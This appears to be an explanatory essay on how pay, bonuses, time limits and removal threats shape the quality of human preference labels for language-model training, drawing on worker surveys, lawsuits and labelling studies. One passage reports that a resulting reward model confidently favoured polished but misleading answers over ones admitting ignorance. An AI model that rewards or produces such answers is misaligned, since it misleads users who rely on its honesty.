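The median respondent reported earning $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who earns $435 for 29 paid hours and waits another eight hours unpaid makes $11.76 an hour overall.

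Some companies give workers an estimated time for each task. More than half of the survey respondents who had these time limits said they were often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The Communications Workers of America also lists complaints about unpaid training, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work.

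Workers elsewhere told AFP about similar problems. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of an association of data labellers in Nairobi, described working up to 20 hours a day for poor pay that might never arrive. In several American lawsuits, workers accused Scale AI of not paying them and of wrongly treating them as contractors. Dawn reports that Scale declined to comment on the cases but said its pay bands were clear and its hourly rates met or exceeded local minimum wages. Scale also said it warned workers about sensitive topics, let them abandon a task at any time and offered mental-health support.

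### Does more effort improve a comparison?

Ho and colleagues found that bonuses helped only on tasks where trying harder produced better work. When labellers compare two answers, trying harder improves only some of their judgements.

Liu and colleagues offer a model of partial effort that makes the difference clear. If answers A and B have Bradley-Terry scores a and b, a worker with effort θ, between 0 and 1, prefers A with probability

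1/(1 + e^(θ(b − a))).

A worker whose effort θ is 1 sees the full difference between the answers, and one whose effort is 0 chooses at random. If fully attentive people would prefer A 90% of the time, halving their effort cuts this to 75%, whereas a 60% preference falls only to 55%. Effort therefore matters less on close calls, and Meta's experience suggests that these become more common as models improve.

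In the model, careless workers choose more randomly, but real ones may instead favour whichever answer looks better. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, yet workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. A few seconds of checking could have reversed those choices. The researchers hadn't expected much fact-checking, and workers paid by the task had a reason to avoid it.

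The resulting reward model had a similar weakness. On a separate set of test pairs, it made three high-confidence errors, each time favouring a polished but misleading answer over one that admitted ignorance. Researchers had written the example behind at least the worst error, so that example may have been unlike anything in the training data.

A bonus could therefore improve labels considerably on pairs where the more attractive answer contains an error, but hardly at all on pairs that differ only in tone. If most pairs are of the second kind, the average effect will look small even though the bonus has improved the labels that matter most. More effort can't help a worker who lacks the knowledge to recognise the error, so in those cases the requester has to pay for an expert.

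### Can the requester check accuracy?

Harris and Ho and colleagues could pay for good work because they had a standard to measure it against. For preferences, even the researchers' own answers are an unreliable standard. Researchers on the summarisation project agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a worker with exactly the same judgment would also match them about 73% of the time. On a test of 100 such pairs with a strict 75% pass mark, that worker would fail almost two times in three.

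OpenAI's 75% cut-off for InstructGPT was soft and applied to different material, so it may have been more lenient than this. Still, a bonus tied to such a score would depend heavily on luck. Liu and colleagues add that a developer can't judge workers by the finished model's performance either, because too many other things affect it.

Rubrics are easier to check than preferences. A second lawyer can look up whether a rubric gives the right deadline for suing, and can say whether an important criterion is missing. Expert work may therefore be closer to the older experiments, which had objective standards, than the comparisons that developers bought from general workers in 2022 were. But checking is expensive because it takes another lawyer's time.

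### Hourly pay and the threat of removal

Workers paid by the hour don't lose earnings by slowing down, which is probably part of why the planet hunters paid by the minute did better work than those paid by the graph. But developers and vendors put other pressures on hourly workers. OpenAI's summarisation workers had to reach a minimum speed as well as a minimum level of agreement, and task time limits can bring back the incentive to rush. Above all, contractors can lose their jobs. Suppose removal would cost the worker in the union's survey ten weeks' pay, or $4,350. If careless work raises the chance of removal by one percentage point, working carefully is worth $43.50, far more than most of the bonuses that researchers offered on Mechanical Turk.

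The fear of losing the job is a larger version of the fear of rejection that Ho and colleagues thought explained their results. An hourly raise could strengthen this fear by giving workers more to lose. Economists call a wage set above the going rate for this reason an efficiency wage.

The threat of losing access to work encourages care only if workers believe that care will protect them. If projects end without warning and nobody explains the scores, careful workers may expect to lose access as soon as careless ones. Workers' complaints about unclear metrics and lost work therefore matter for label quality as well as fairness. If the testimony is accurate, some companies are putting workers under the stress of insecure work without getting much more careful labelling.

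### Rewarding agreement with the requester

Removing workers for disagreeing also gives them a reason to hide their own preferences. According to Díaz and colleagues, workers tend to think requesters are better informed, so they try to judge ambiguous questions as the requester would, often without knowing what the work is for. Paying a bonus for matching the researchers' labels, or threatening to dismiss workers who don't match them, strengthens that tendency.

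The harm done by a bonus for matching the researchers' labels depends on what the labels are for. If a developer wants workers to put truthfulness ahead of helpfulness, it is asking them to apply its policy and can reasonably reward them for doing so. But if it wants to know which of two honest answers people would rather read, the same bonus leads workers to guess the researchers' taste instead of reporting their own. A bonus for matching the majority has a similar effect, except that workers guess each other's taste.

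Anthropic chose workers by their writing, which put less pressure on them to conform. This may have contributed to the low agreement rate of 63%, but it is impossible to tell from that figure how much of the disagreement was carelessness and how much was honest difference. Removing people for inconsistency can also change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the most inconsistent people shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

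### The missing pay experiment

Apparently no one has published a randomised trial of how pay affects preference labels for language models. In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues compared gold questions with attention checks, but they offered all 90 people the same bonus. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied training and wording while aiming for $15 an hour throughout. When they found that people without training finished in about half the time, they halved the payment for a later experiment that had no training.

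A large developer could afford such a trial. If labels were independent, detecting a rise in accuracy from 73% to 76% would take about 3,300 labels in each of two groups. The total is less than 1% of the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2. The real number would be higher because labels from the same person tend to resemble each other. For the same reason, the developer would need many workers in each group rather than five prolific ones.

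The trial's outcome measure would matter as much as its size. If the trial measured agreement with the researchers, a bonus could appear to improve labels when it only made people conform. The trial could use the same mix of pairs as the proposed test of written reasons, some with a factual error and some that differ only in style.
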